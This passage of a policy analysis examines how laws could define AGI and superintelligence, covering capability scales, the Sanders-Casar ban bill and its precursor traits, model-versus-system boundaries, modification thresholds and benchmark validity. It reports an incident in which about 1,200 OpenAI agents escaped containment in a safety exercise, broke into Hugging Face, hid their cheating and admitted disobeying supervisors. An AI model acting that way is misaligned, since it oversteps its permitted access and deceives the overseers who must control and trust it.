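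*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a scale that rates AI systems by how well they perform and on how wide a range of tasks. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system has to reach its level on a wide range of tasks, and a general system at the superhuman level counts as artificial superintelligence. The paper puts ChatGPT one level below competent. It leaves the choice of tasks to later work, so it gives regulators terms for levels of capability but no test for deciding which level a system has reached.

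*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) supplied many of the missing tests. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a widely used theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth up to ten points. A model's AGI score is the total, and only a system that scores 100 is an AGI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, publicised the definition in its *AI Safety Newsletter #64*.

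| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

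Each ability has narrower components with example tests, so two evaluators could find out where they disagree. Both models scored zero on storing memories because neither kept learning from experience after training. Developers can hide this gap by letting a model read a very long record of earlier work or search through its own notes. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count these workarounds as having the ability. A regulator would have to adopt the same rule explicitly, since a company could otherwise argue either that the workarounds count or that they don't.

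The total can mislead in the same way as the averages that Burden and colleagues tested for general-purpose models. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 points with no long-term memory, and they recommend looking at the separate scores. Requiring all 100 points avoids this error but creates another, because a system that did mathematics better than any person and could break into most computers would not be an AGI if it lost one point for hearing.

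The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. Mathematics contributes at most ten points, so a model that proves theorems mathematicians have failed to prove for a century scores no higher than one that knows calculus. The method could therefore support a legal definition of AGI but not of superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe only in words, as AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all areas of interest.

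### Matching human workers

Another approach is to test AI on work that people are paid to do. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals an average of about 29 hours. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

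No model met the staff standard on any task in Epoch AI's test on its own work, but graders also gave partial marks, which averaged 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 82% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models matched the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models were weaker at research, where they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

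Claude Fable 5.2 therefore matched professionals on 41.3% of one set of tasks and on none of another, though it earned most of the available marks on the second set. These results are compatible because the two sets contain different kinds of work. A freelance project comes with a brief, and the client wants a finished product that fits it. Epoch's researchers often have to decide which question is worth asking, and a report that is 82% right may still be unpublishable. A law that covered AI able to "match human workers" would need to specify the workers, the tasks and the pass mark, and any of these choices could change whether a system was covered.

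Human professionals would also score below 100% on the Remote Labor Index. The index compares AI work with one professional's finished work, and a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse. To use the index to decide whether AI had reached human performance, a regulator would first need to have other professionals repeat the projects. If they matched the originals 60% of the time, for example, the human score would be 60%.

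### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Some legislators now want to base a ban on such a comparison. In September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban superintelligent AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, later that month. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

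Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would apply the term to any system that outperforms people cognitively in most domains or tasks, or that would be able to plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Developers would also have to stop work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced systems.

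The first definition was wider when the sponsors announced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The Remote Labor Index would have been relevant evidence under that wording, because it counts results at least as good as a professional's. It can't show that a model exceeds professionals, since equal and far better results both count as successes.

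Neither version specifies which humans to compare with. On the *Levels of AGI* scale, a system that beats the median skilled adult is several levels below one that beats everyone, though both exceed human performance in some sense. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, is narrower because it combines conditions. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises the bill's definition of superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains and potentially modify itself to escape human control. The bill would create a program to assess such systems, so a vague definition would do less harm there than in a criminal ban.

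### The precursor traits

The Sanders-Casar bill also covers earlier warning signs. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and names six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. They include automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to modify its own functions, deceiving humans, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

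| Trait | Does a test exist? | What a regulator would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Partly: evaluators can set research tasks and estimate how much faster a laboratory progresses | How much acceleration is "great", and how much of the work must be automatic |
| Hacking into computers | Yes: evaluators can have a model attack real software offline | Which targets, at what cost and with how much human help |
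| Help with weapons design | Partly for biology, through question sets and trials with people; nuclear tests need classified knowledge | How much help, for whom, compared with what |
| Deceiving humans | Partly: evaluators can stage situations in which lying would help the model | Whether one lie is enough, and whether lying on instruction counts |
| Modifying its own functions | Yes for the plain fact: an inspector can check whether a system changed its code or internal values | Which changes matter |

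The hacking trait is the easiest to turn into a rule. Epoch's offline test of GLM 5.3 had named targets, a cost for each attack and a clear sign of success, and an agency could write all three into a regulation. Deception is much harder. Any capable language model can state something false when a user asks it to play a dishonest character, so a test of ability would cover nearly all of them. The sponsors presumably fear a model that deceives people for its own ends, which is a tendency that a model may show in one situation and not in another.

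Taken literally, the last trait, self-modification, has little to do with superintelligence, because a spam filter that retrains itself on new messages also modifies its own functions. S. 2938 avoids this problem by tying self-modification to escaping human control, but that link is much harder to test than whether the system has changed.

### Does the bill cover today's systems?

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models leading companies already have. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models can bypass restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, and the bill lists both traits. A prosecutor could argue about whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, but automating research is enough by itself.

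Evidence from 2026 mostly supports this reading. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) describes disclosures by leading laboratories in September that AI was increasingly building its next version. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. For hacking and deception, one incident may be enough evidence. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to each other that they were disobeying their supervisors.

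The bill's ban on possession would also apply to people outside the laboratories. Anyone in the United States who kept a copy of GLM 5.3 would seem to possess a system that can hack into computers. The penalties run to 20 years in prison in some cases, and Reason points out that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Covering present systems is largely the sponsors' purpose. They believe that companies are already building something they can't control, and Sanders told reporters that letting them make it more advanced would be irresponsible. He compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to stop "machines humans cannot control". Casar rejects voluntary commitments based on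 each company's tolerance for risk, arguing that no other industry works that way. He also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

This addresses the complaint that the bill covers current models, but not the complaint about how it covers them. Unlike the pause, which is temporary and has a numerical threshold, the precursor ban has no such threshold and, according to Reason, no end date. The prison sentences would therefore depend on the vaguer of the two rules. The sponsors' first summary suggests a milder approach for some systems, in which the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and reserve destruction for superintelligence itself.

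The AI researcher Gary Marcus shares many of the sponsors' concerns but opposes a permanent ban by one country. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. A pause would also suit the current tests better than a permanent ban, since an agency could use the time to write the missing pass marks.

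### Banning an outcome

The bill's second definition, a system able to destroy or disempower humanity, covers the outcome that worries people most, but it is also the hardest to apply. The only conclusive proof that a system could do this would be that it had done so, and by then it might be too late to enforce the law. Before then, a prosecutor would have only predictions from experts, who disagree widely about what AI could do, and a developer could always find a credible expert to testify that its model was harmless.

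Criminal law makes this worse, because people need fair notice of what is forbidden. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for an ordinary person to understand or that invites arbitrary enforcement. An engineer can't look up whether a planned model could disempower humanity. The lawyers conclude that a ban needs earlier signs that an inspector can measure. Nuclear inspectors work this way, without having to predict whether anyone will build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb.

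One reply is that the law often punishes people for creating a risk. Reckless driving, for example, is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. But judges and juries know from experience which kinds of driving cause crashes. They have no such experience of superintelligence, so what they counted as "reckless" would depend on which expert was most persuasive.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model. It prohibits toxic chemicals in general unless they are for permitted purposes, and separately lists particular chemicals for declaration and inspection. The general ban covers chemicals that have not been invented yet, while inspectors focus on the listed ones. A superintelligence law could similarly prohibit the outcome in general and tie routine duties to measurable signs of it. A developer that stayed below every listed limit could still break the law if the danger was obvious. The Sanders-Casar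 bill has roughly this structure, with precursors listed alongside the main definition, but most of the precursors are nearly as vague as the outcome.

A legislature could also require developers to prove that a model is safe before release, as drug companies must, so that the regulator would not have to prove that it was catastrophic. The bill partly does this by requiring companies to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment. But no finite set of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability, because someone may later find a prompt or tool that reveals it. If the law required certainty, no advanced model would pass. Some supporters of a ban would welcome that, but a legislature that wanted to allow approvals would have to specify how much evidence was enough.

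Measurable signs involve a trade-off between clarity and early warning, as OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement shows. One version is met if AI has produced a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and has kept up that pace for several months. METR's estimate of a doubling, though it measures something slightly different, suggests that Anthropic was still well short of this in November 2026. A regulator could check this pace from a company's records, but only after months of very rapid progress. OpenAI's other version, a "superhuman research scientist agent", could give an earlier warning, but an evaluator would first have to decide what counts as superhuman research. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. His current bill uses the term once and doesn't define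 it.

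## What is being classified: a model, a system, a modified version or a company?

A test result applies to what the evaluator tested, which is seldom a model alone. When researchers at Epoch AI had GLM 5.3 attack Firefox, the result applied to the model with the tools they gave it and the roughly $1,000 they spent on each attack. The same model might have done better or worse in another set-up. A law that bases duties on such results has to specify whether it covers the model, the system around it, a modified version or the company behind it.

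The AI Act has one set of duties for models and another for systems, so a company needs to know which of the two it has. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" by itself. California's SB 53 defines "artificial intelligence model" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws), but its wording closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI *system*.

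### Where a model ends

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, trace much of the confusion to the OECD. Between 2019 and 2024, its texts used "model" for a representation of the outside world, for one component of a system and for the system's whole logic. After screening 896 academic papers and reviewing more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, they propose two definitions for AI built on neural networks:

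- A model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, meaning the specification of how to compute an output from them.
- A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration connecting these and any other components.

An engineer can apply the first definition by checking whether training set the values inside a component.

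| Component | What it does | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and architecture | Turn an input into an output | Yes |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Adds a small set of trained parameters to an existing model | Yes |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | No |
| Retrieval database | Supplies documents for the model to consult | No |
| Temperature setting | Controls how random the output is | No |
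| Input or output filter | Blocks or changes some messages | Disputed if the filter was itself trained |

Sun and colleagues classify filters inconsistently. In their table, they say a trained filter may be part of the model, but they later classify filters as system components. The later classification fits their reasoning better, because they count trained parts as one model only if the parts can't do their job separately, and a filter can work separately.

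Companies often sell a whole system and call it a model. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but has called the equivalent document a "System Card" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still used "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document describes safety filters in the product. A regulator reading a score in any of these documents has to find out which components were switched on during the test.

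### The AlienChat case

In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app with paid subscriptions, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model, and the app routinely generated sexually explicit content. The developers argued that the underlying model could already generate such content. The court emphasised what they had added or changed, including the system prompt, the safety settings and the design of the interactions.

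Under Sun and colleagues' proposed definitions, all of these are part of the system, and the developers had not modified the model. Sun and colleagues therefore agree with the court that the app's behaviour came from system-level choices.

The definitions show where each component belongs but not how much it contributed. An evaluator could test the effect of AlienChat's instructions by sending the model the same messages with those instructions and with neutral ones, then comparing the replies. If the model wrote explicit content just as readily under neutral instructions, the developers' argument would be much stronger.

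### One model on both sides of a line

Instructions, tools and scaffolding can change what a model achieves without changing the model. Scaffolding is software that organises a model's work into steps and sometimes runs several copies of it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such improvements, along with inexpensive fine-tuning. Most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. An improvement of that size could make a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

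Suppose a law covers any model that can solve half of a set of hacking problems, and a certain model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in one attempt. If the scaffolding can recognise a working solution and otherwise lets the model try again, the chance of success within n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^n

This gives 49% for three attempts and 59% for four, so one extra attempt moves the model over the threshold. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model tends to fail on the same problems repeatedly. The law would still need to specify the number of attempts, along with the tools, the instructions and the budget.

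The European Commission accepts that a model below the state of the art may pose systemic risk through scaffolding, so additions that make a model more capable can count towards its classification. In its guidelines, the Commission strongly advises providers who contest a classification to describe the tools they expect the model to use. But it doesn't accept safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, as a reason for exempting a model.

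This asymmetry is reasonable, as it was in Executive Order 14110, but no provider can test every tool its customers will later build. A regulator could classify models by their performance in a published standard set-up, improve that set-up as tools get better, and make companies that build stronger systems test their own additions.

### Twelve hundred agents

An AI agent combines a model with tools and often a memory, so Sun and colleagues classify it as a system. This classification works for one agent but is difficult to apply to a group. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) said that hundreds of them coordinated.

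Each agent had its own model, interface and configuration, which makes 1,200 systems. But the agents also coordinated, which connected them and could make them a single system. The proposed definition requires a configuration that connects the components, but doesn't specify whether someone must have designed it. Sun and colleagues allow one system to contain others, so both counts could be correct. They also don't specify whether an agent's tools are part of the system, so the system's boundary could extend further.

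A regulator would still have to decide what to test, because testing one agent reveals little about what hundreds can do together. Sun and colleagues argue that the legal boundary is useful only to the extent that it matches who controls what. On that principle, a law could treat all the agents a company runs in the same evaluation or product as a single system. OpenAI would then have been responsible for the group even though it had not intended the agents to form one. The rule would work less well if agents from several companies coordinated, because no company would control the whole group.

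### When a changed model becomes a new one

The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base, would therefore count as one model, although R1 is much better at reasoning. The provider must keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks as the model changes.

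Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

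The new provider's documentation has to cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities too, and the new provider takes on the extra duties.

The criterion is a fraction because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed amount of compute would catch routine changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach a third. The criterion also applies to each company's modification separately, so five companies could each add 20% of the original compute in turn, doubling the total, without any of them meeting it.

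Distillation needs separate treatment because the student model need not reuse the teacher model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute used to generate training data with it, unless that data is public. Publishing the data could therefore move a small model distilled from Llama 3.1 405B from above the threshold to far below it.

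Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute for both distilled and quantized versions. That looks right for quantized models, which reuse the original's parameters, but for distilled models the Commission's annex explicitly excludes the compute used to train the original, or "teacher", model.

### Comparing behaviour instead

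Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose testing a model before and after the change. They wrote for the Joint Research Centre but give their own views. They would measure the four abilities that Burden and colleagues chose for identifying general-purpose models, and add up the differences:

distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

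Here b₁ to b₄ are the original model's ability scores and a₁ to a₄ are the modified model's. If several companies in turn change the same abilities in the same direction, the distances for their modifications add up to the total change, so a regulator could track a chain of modifications.

A second method compares the two models' answers to individual questions and corrects for chance:

agreement score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

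Two unrelated models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would give the same answer about 65% of the time. If the original and modified models give the same answer 95% of the time, their score is (0.95 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The two methods can give different results. A modified model might get as many questions right as the original but not the same ones, which would lower the agreement score while its abilities stayed the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer comparing abilities, because general-purpose models have to perform many kinds of task and answer-by-answer results depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. They leave policymakers to decide how large a difference makes a modified model a new one.

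### Where the two tests disagree

DeepSeek made its distilled 14-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning a Qwen model from Alibaba, so it was modifying another company's model. Alibaba trained the Qwen 2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the one DeepSeek used. A third of that is 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples. Even if each example contained 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on the full set three times, the total would be 24 billion tokens. The modification would have taken 6 × (14 × 10^9) × (24 × 10^9), or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 0.13% of the original compute and 1/250 of the amount needed to meet the Commission's criterion.

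The published results for the distilled model suggest ability scores of roughly 3.9 for attention and search, 3.9 for language, 4.2 for abstraction and 4.4 for quantitative and logical reasoning. Suppose the original Qwen model scored 3.9, 3.9, 3.6 and 3.2. The distance between the two models would be 0 + 0 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. If a regulator had set the threshold at 1, the distilled model would count as a new model and DeepSeek would be its provider.

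Conversely, a company might add 40% to a model's training compute using text much like the original data, and barely change the model's abilities. The modification would meet the Commission's criterion but fall below the behavioural threshold.

The behavioural result is closer to the Commission's own standard, which is whether the model has changed significantly. Technology's Legal Edge reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly and materially changed capabilities using far less than a third of the original compute. Because the one-third criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that DeepSeek was the provider, but a company that relied on the threshold would have no warning of this.

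A company can calculate compute before starting work, whereas measuring behaviour requires testing both models, which Pacchiardi and colleagues admit may be moderately burdensome. A low threshold could also turn many hobbyists into regulated providers. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest experiments to test how well less burdensome measures, such as compute or the amount of data, predict changes in ability for each common technique. A regulator could then set a different compute limit for each technique instead of using one-third for all of them.

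Neither test reliably detects the removal of safeguards. Sun and colleagues point out that a little fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests while barely changing its ability scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest also measuring a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, but leave this for future work. For a model with dangerous abilities, that measurement may matter more than any of the four ability scores.

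The same question arises under California's SB 53. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a developer must publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A company that retrains a model to refuse fewer requests would need to know whether that change counts as substantial.

### Revenue and research spending

A law can avoid some of these boundary problems by classifying the company. SB 53 does this in part, by reserving most of its duties for large frontier developers. These developers and their affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Counting affiliates stops a large company from getting out of these duties by moving its model into a small subsidiary.

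Revenue is easy to verify, because companies already keep accounts for tax authorities and investors. It also indicates whether a company can afford lawyers, evaluators and security staff. But it reveals little about a company's research. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a very capable model and have no revenue because it sells nothing.

Research spending would catch that laboratory. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would limit the share of compute that "very large frontier developers" can devote to frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that a developer would qualify if it met two conditions:

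- It spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including compute and staff pay, over the past 12 months.
- It has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, worry that companies could easily avoid the definition. The $1 billion threshold counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company with a research budget of $1.3 billion could escape it by spending $400 million on smaller models. Algorithmic progress is making such models more useful for research. They also worry that large developers could leave some of the research to start-ups and later benefit from the results.

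Someone also has to decide which spending counts as research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their compute and sort it into categories such as serving customers and improving capabilities. They concede that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. They would count safety experiments that also make the model more useful as capabilities research. A company close to a legal limit would have reason to argue otherwise, so Dean and Larsen want an outside auditor to check the figures.

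### Counting users

A law can also classify a model by its use. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act allows classification based on either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the EU market due to the model's "reach". Under Annex XIII, the Commission presumes such an impact once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It also considers the number of registered end-users.

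*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote. Counting indirect exposure would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model.

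Röttger and colleagues support the criterion because a model's effect on society depends partly on how many people use it. A slight political bias has little effect on society if a thousand people use the model, but it could shift public opinion if millions do. This could happen even if the model isn't among the most capable and nobody misuses it. They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think its harms are almost certainly happening already.

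Under one proposal, companies offering access to a model would report each month how many people in the EU sent it more than a set number of requests. The authority would add up the reported numbers for each model. It might require reports only from companies with thousands of users, and treat reach as relevant to systemic risk only when a model has millions of users.

Counting only the customers who connect their own software to a model would miss most of the people using it. Suppose 40 companies use a model this way, and one of them runs an app with 3 million monthly users. The model's host would report 40 users, and the app's operator would report 3 million. The total would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues consider the overlap negligible. They reject surveys because most people don't know which version of a model they are using, and they reject download counts because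 these don't show how many people use a model in a given month.

### The small firm with a dangerous model

The table compares four imaginary developers. In this example, the first two have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the authority sets the limit for reach at one million monthly users.

| Developer | Revenue above $500 million | Research spending above $1 billion | Reach above one million |
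|---|---|---|---|
| Large chatbot company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research laboratory with no products | No | Yes | No |
| Start-up with a popular app built on its own modest model | No | No | Yes |
| Small firm with a model that can break into web browsers | No | No | No |

The last row shows the main objection to classifying companies or counting users. Governor Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that the bill did not protect against risks from small developers. SB 53 addresses this by requiring transparency reports from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. But the requirement applies to a small firm only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

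Size limits could leave out dangerous firms, even though a small firm is unlikely to have a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A small firm could download GLM 5.3, fine-tune it for hacking and offer it to a few dozen customers. Röttger and colleagues would also leave out people who run a model privately for their own use, because these people add little to the total number of users. That makes sense for political bias, but one such person with a hacking model could do a lot of damage.

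Company size is therefore a better basis for deciding how much work a developer must do than for deciding whether its model is dangerous. A law could require even small firms to report dangerous capabilities and secure their models, but require expensive audits and long safety plans only from large companies. The test that triggers the basic duties would have to measure the model's capabilities, including what it can do with readily available tools.

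## When is a benchmark result reliable enough to decide legal status?

Researchers and companies use benchmarks mainly to compare and advertise models, and an error of a few points rarely matters for either purpose. When a score decides legal status, an error of that size can determine whether a company pays for audits or whether anyone examines a dangerous model.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties, already sets a standard for a related kind of test. According to *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), model evaluations under the Code should have internal validity (accuracy under the test's own conditions), external validity (relevance outside the test) and reproducibility. These expectations apply to providers whose models the law already covers. A test that decides who is covered also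 has to work when the provider would benefit from a low score.

### Does the test measure what the law names?

The AI Act refers to capabilities, and a score is evidence of a capability only if the model needed that capability to get the answers right. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, and the model had learned to spot the drain. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A regulator who saw only the original score would have overestimated the model's ability to diagnose collapsed lungs.

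Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the Joint Research Centre but give their own views, reviewed about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024. They grouped the problems with benchmarks into nine areas, including weak construct validity, poor documentation, commercial incentives and gaming. They conclude that benchmarks can't yet be the main way to assure policymakers that a model is safe. Because they deliberately collected papers that criticise benchmarks, their review identifies possible problems but doesn't measure how common they are.

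Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on frequency in *Measuring what Matters*. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences down to 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. A team of 29 experts recorded how each benchmark's creators had designed and justified it.

| What the creators did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
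| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even among the benchmarks that defined what they test, 47.8% tested a contested concept, such as "harmlessness". Experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. A benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was, but a regulator that relied on one would have to argue for its validity, probably in court.

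An exam that works well for people can give misleading results about models. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that American students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would handle larger numbers.

Even a widely cited benchmark needs this kind of checking. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that their guideline of 100 citations can be arbitrary, and Eriksson and colleagues consider citation counts insufficient. Researchers may cite a benchmark because it came out alongside a popular model or because they like its method, and neither reason makes it suitable for a legal decision.

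A benchmark's validity also depends on the decision it is used for. A mix of science, mathematics and programming questions is reasonable evidence of whether a model is among the most advanced overall, which is roughly the test in Article 3(64), but poor evidence of whether the model can break into a hospital's computers.

### Which risks do popular benchmarks cover?

The Code of Practice lists capabilities and tendencies that can contribute to systemic risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well popular benchmarks cover 13 of these capabilities and nine tendencies. It reviewed what five leading developers report, then selected five widely used benchmarks and a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Together, the six contain 194,955 questions.

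Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and tendencies that each one tested. Prandi and colleagues then tried three language models on the same sample and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed most closely with the experts. It scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The model then labelled the whole collection and was allowed to give a question more than one label.

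| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucinating, or presenting false information as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
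| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The benchmarks also had no questions about two tendencies, colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them. On average, they devoted 61.6% of their relevant questions to hallucination and 31.2% to unreliable performance.

The large numbers in the table overstate how much testing takes place. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The labelling treated a wrong factual answer as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 MMLU questions, which matches the benchmark's entire published collection. That collection includes about 100,000 training questions, while the test itself has about 14,000.

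The zeros are more reliable, since a few labelling mistakes wouldn't change the overall finding. But they come from only six general benchmarks. Specialised tests also exist, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which was not in the collection, and Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations.

Grouping the questions by risk can hide the gaps. Prandi and colleagues report that 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, but that figure includes questions on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test manipulation directly. For loss of control they count 844 questions, of which 813 concern misalignment with human values. Most of those cover ethical theories from philosophy exams, and a model can explain an ethical theory without being inclined to follow it. A provider therefore can't use results on these six benchmarks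 to show that its model poses no risk of escaping control.

### Can safety benchmarks fill the gaps?

In another external study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren proposes adding safety benchmarks, which test for harmful behaviour or for abilities linked to a particular danger. Either high general capability or poor safety results could then contribute to a finding of systemic risk. A model with mediocre general scores may still be good at helping with cyberattacks.

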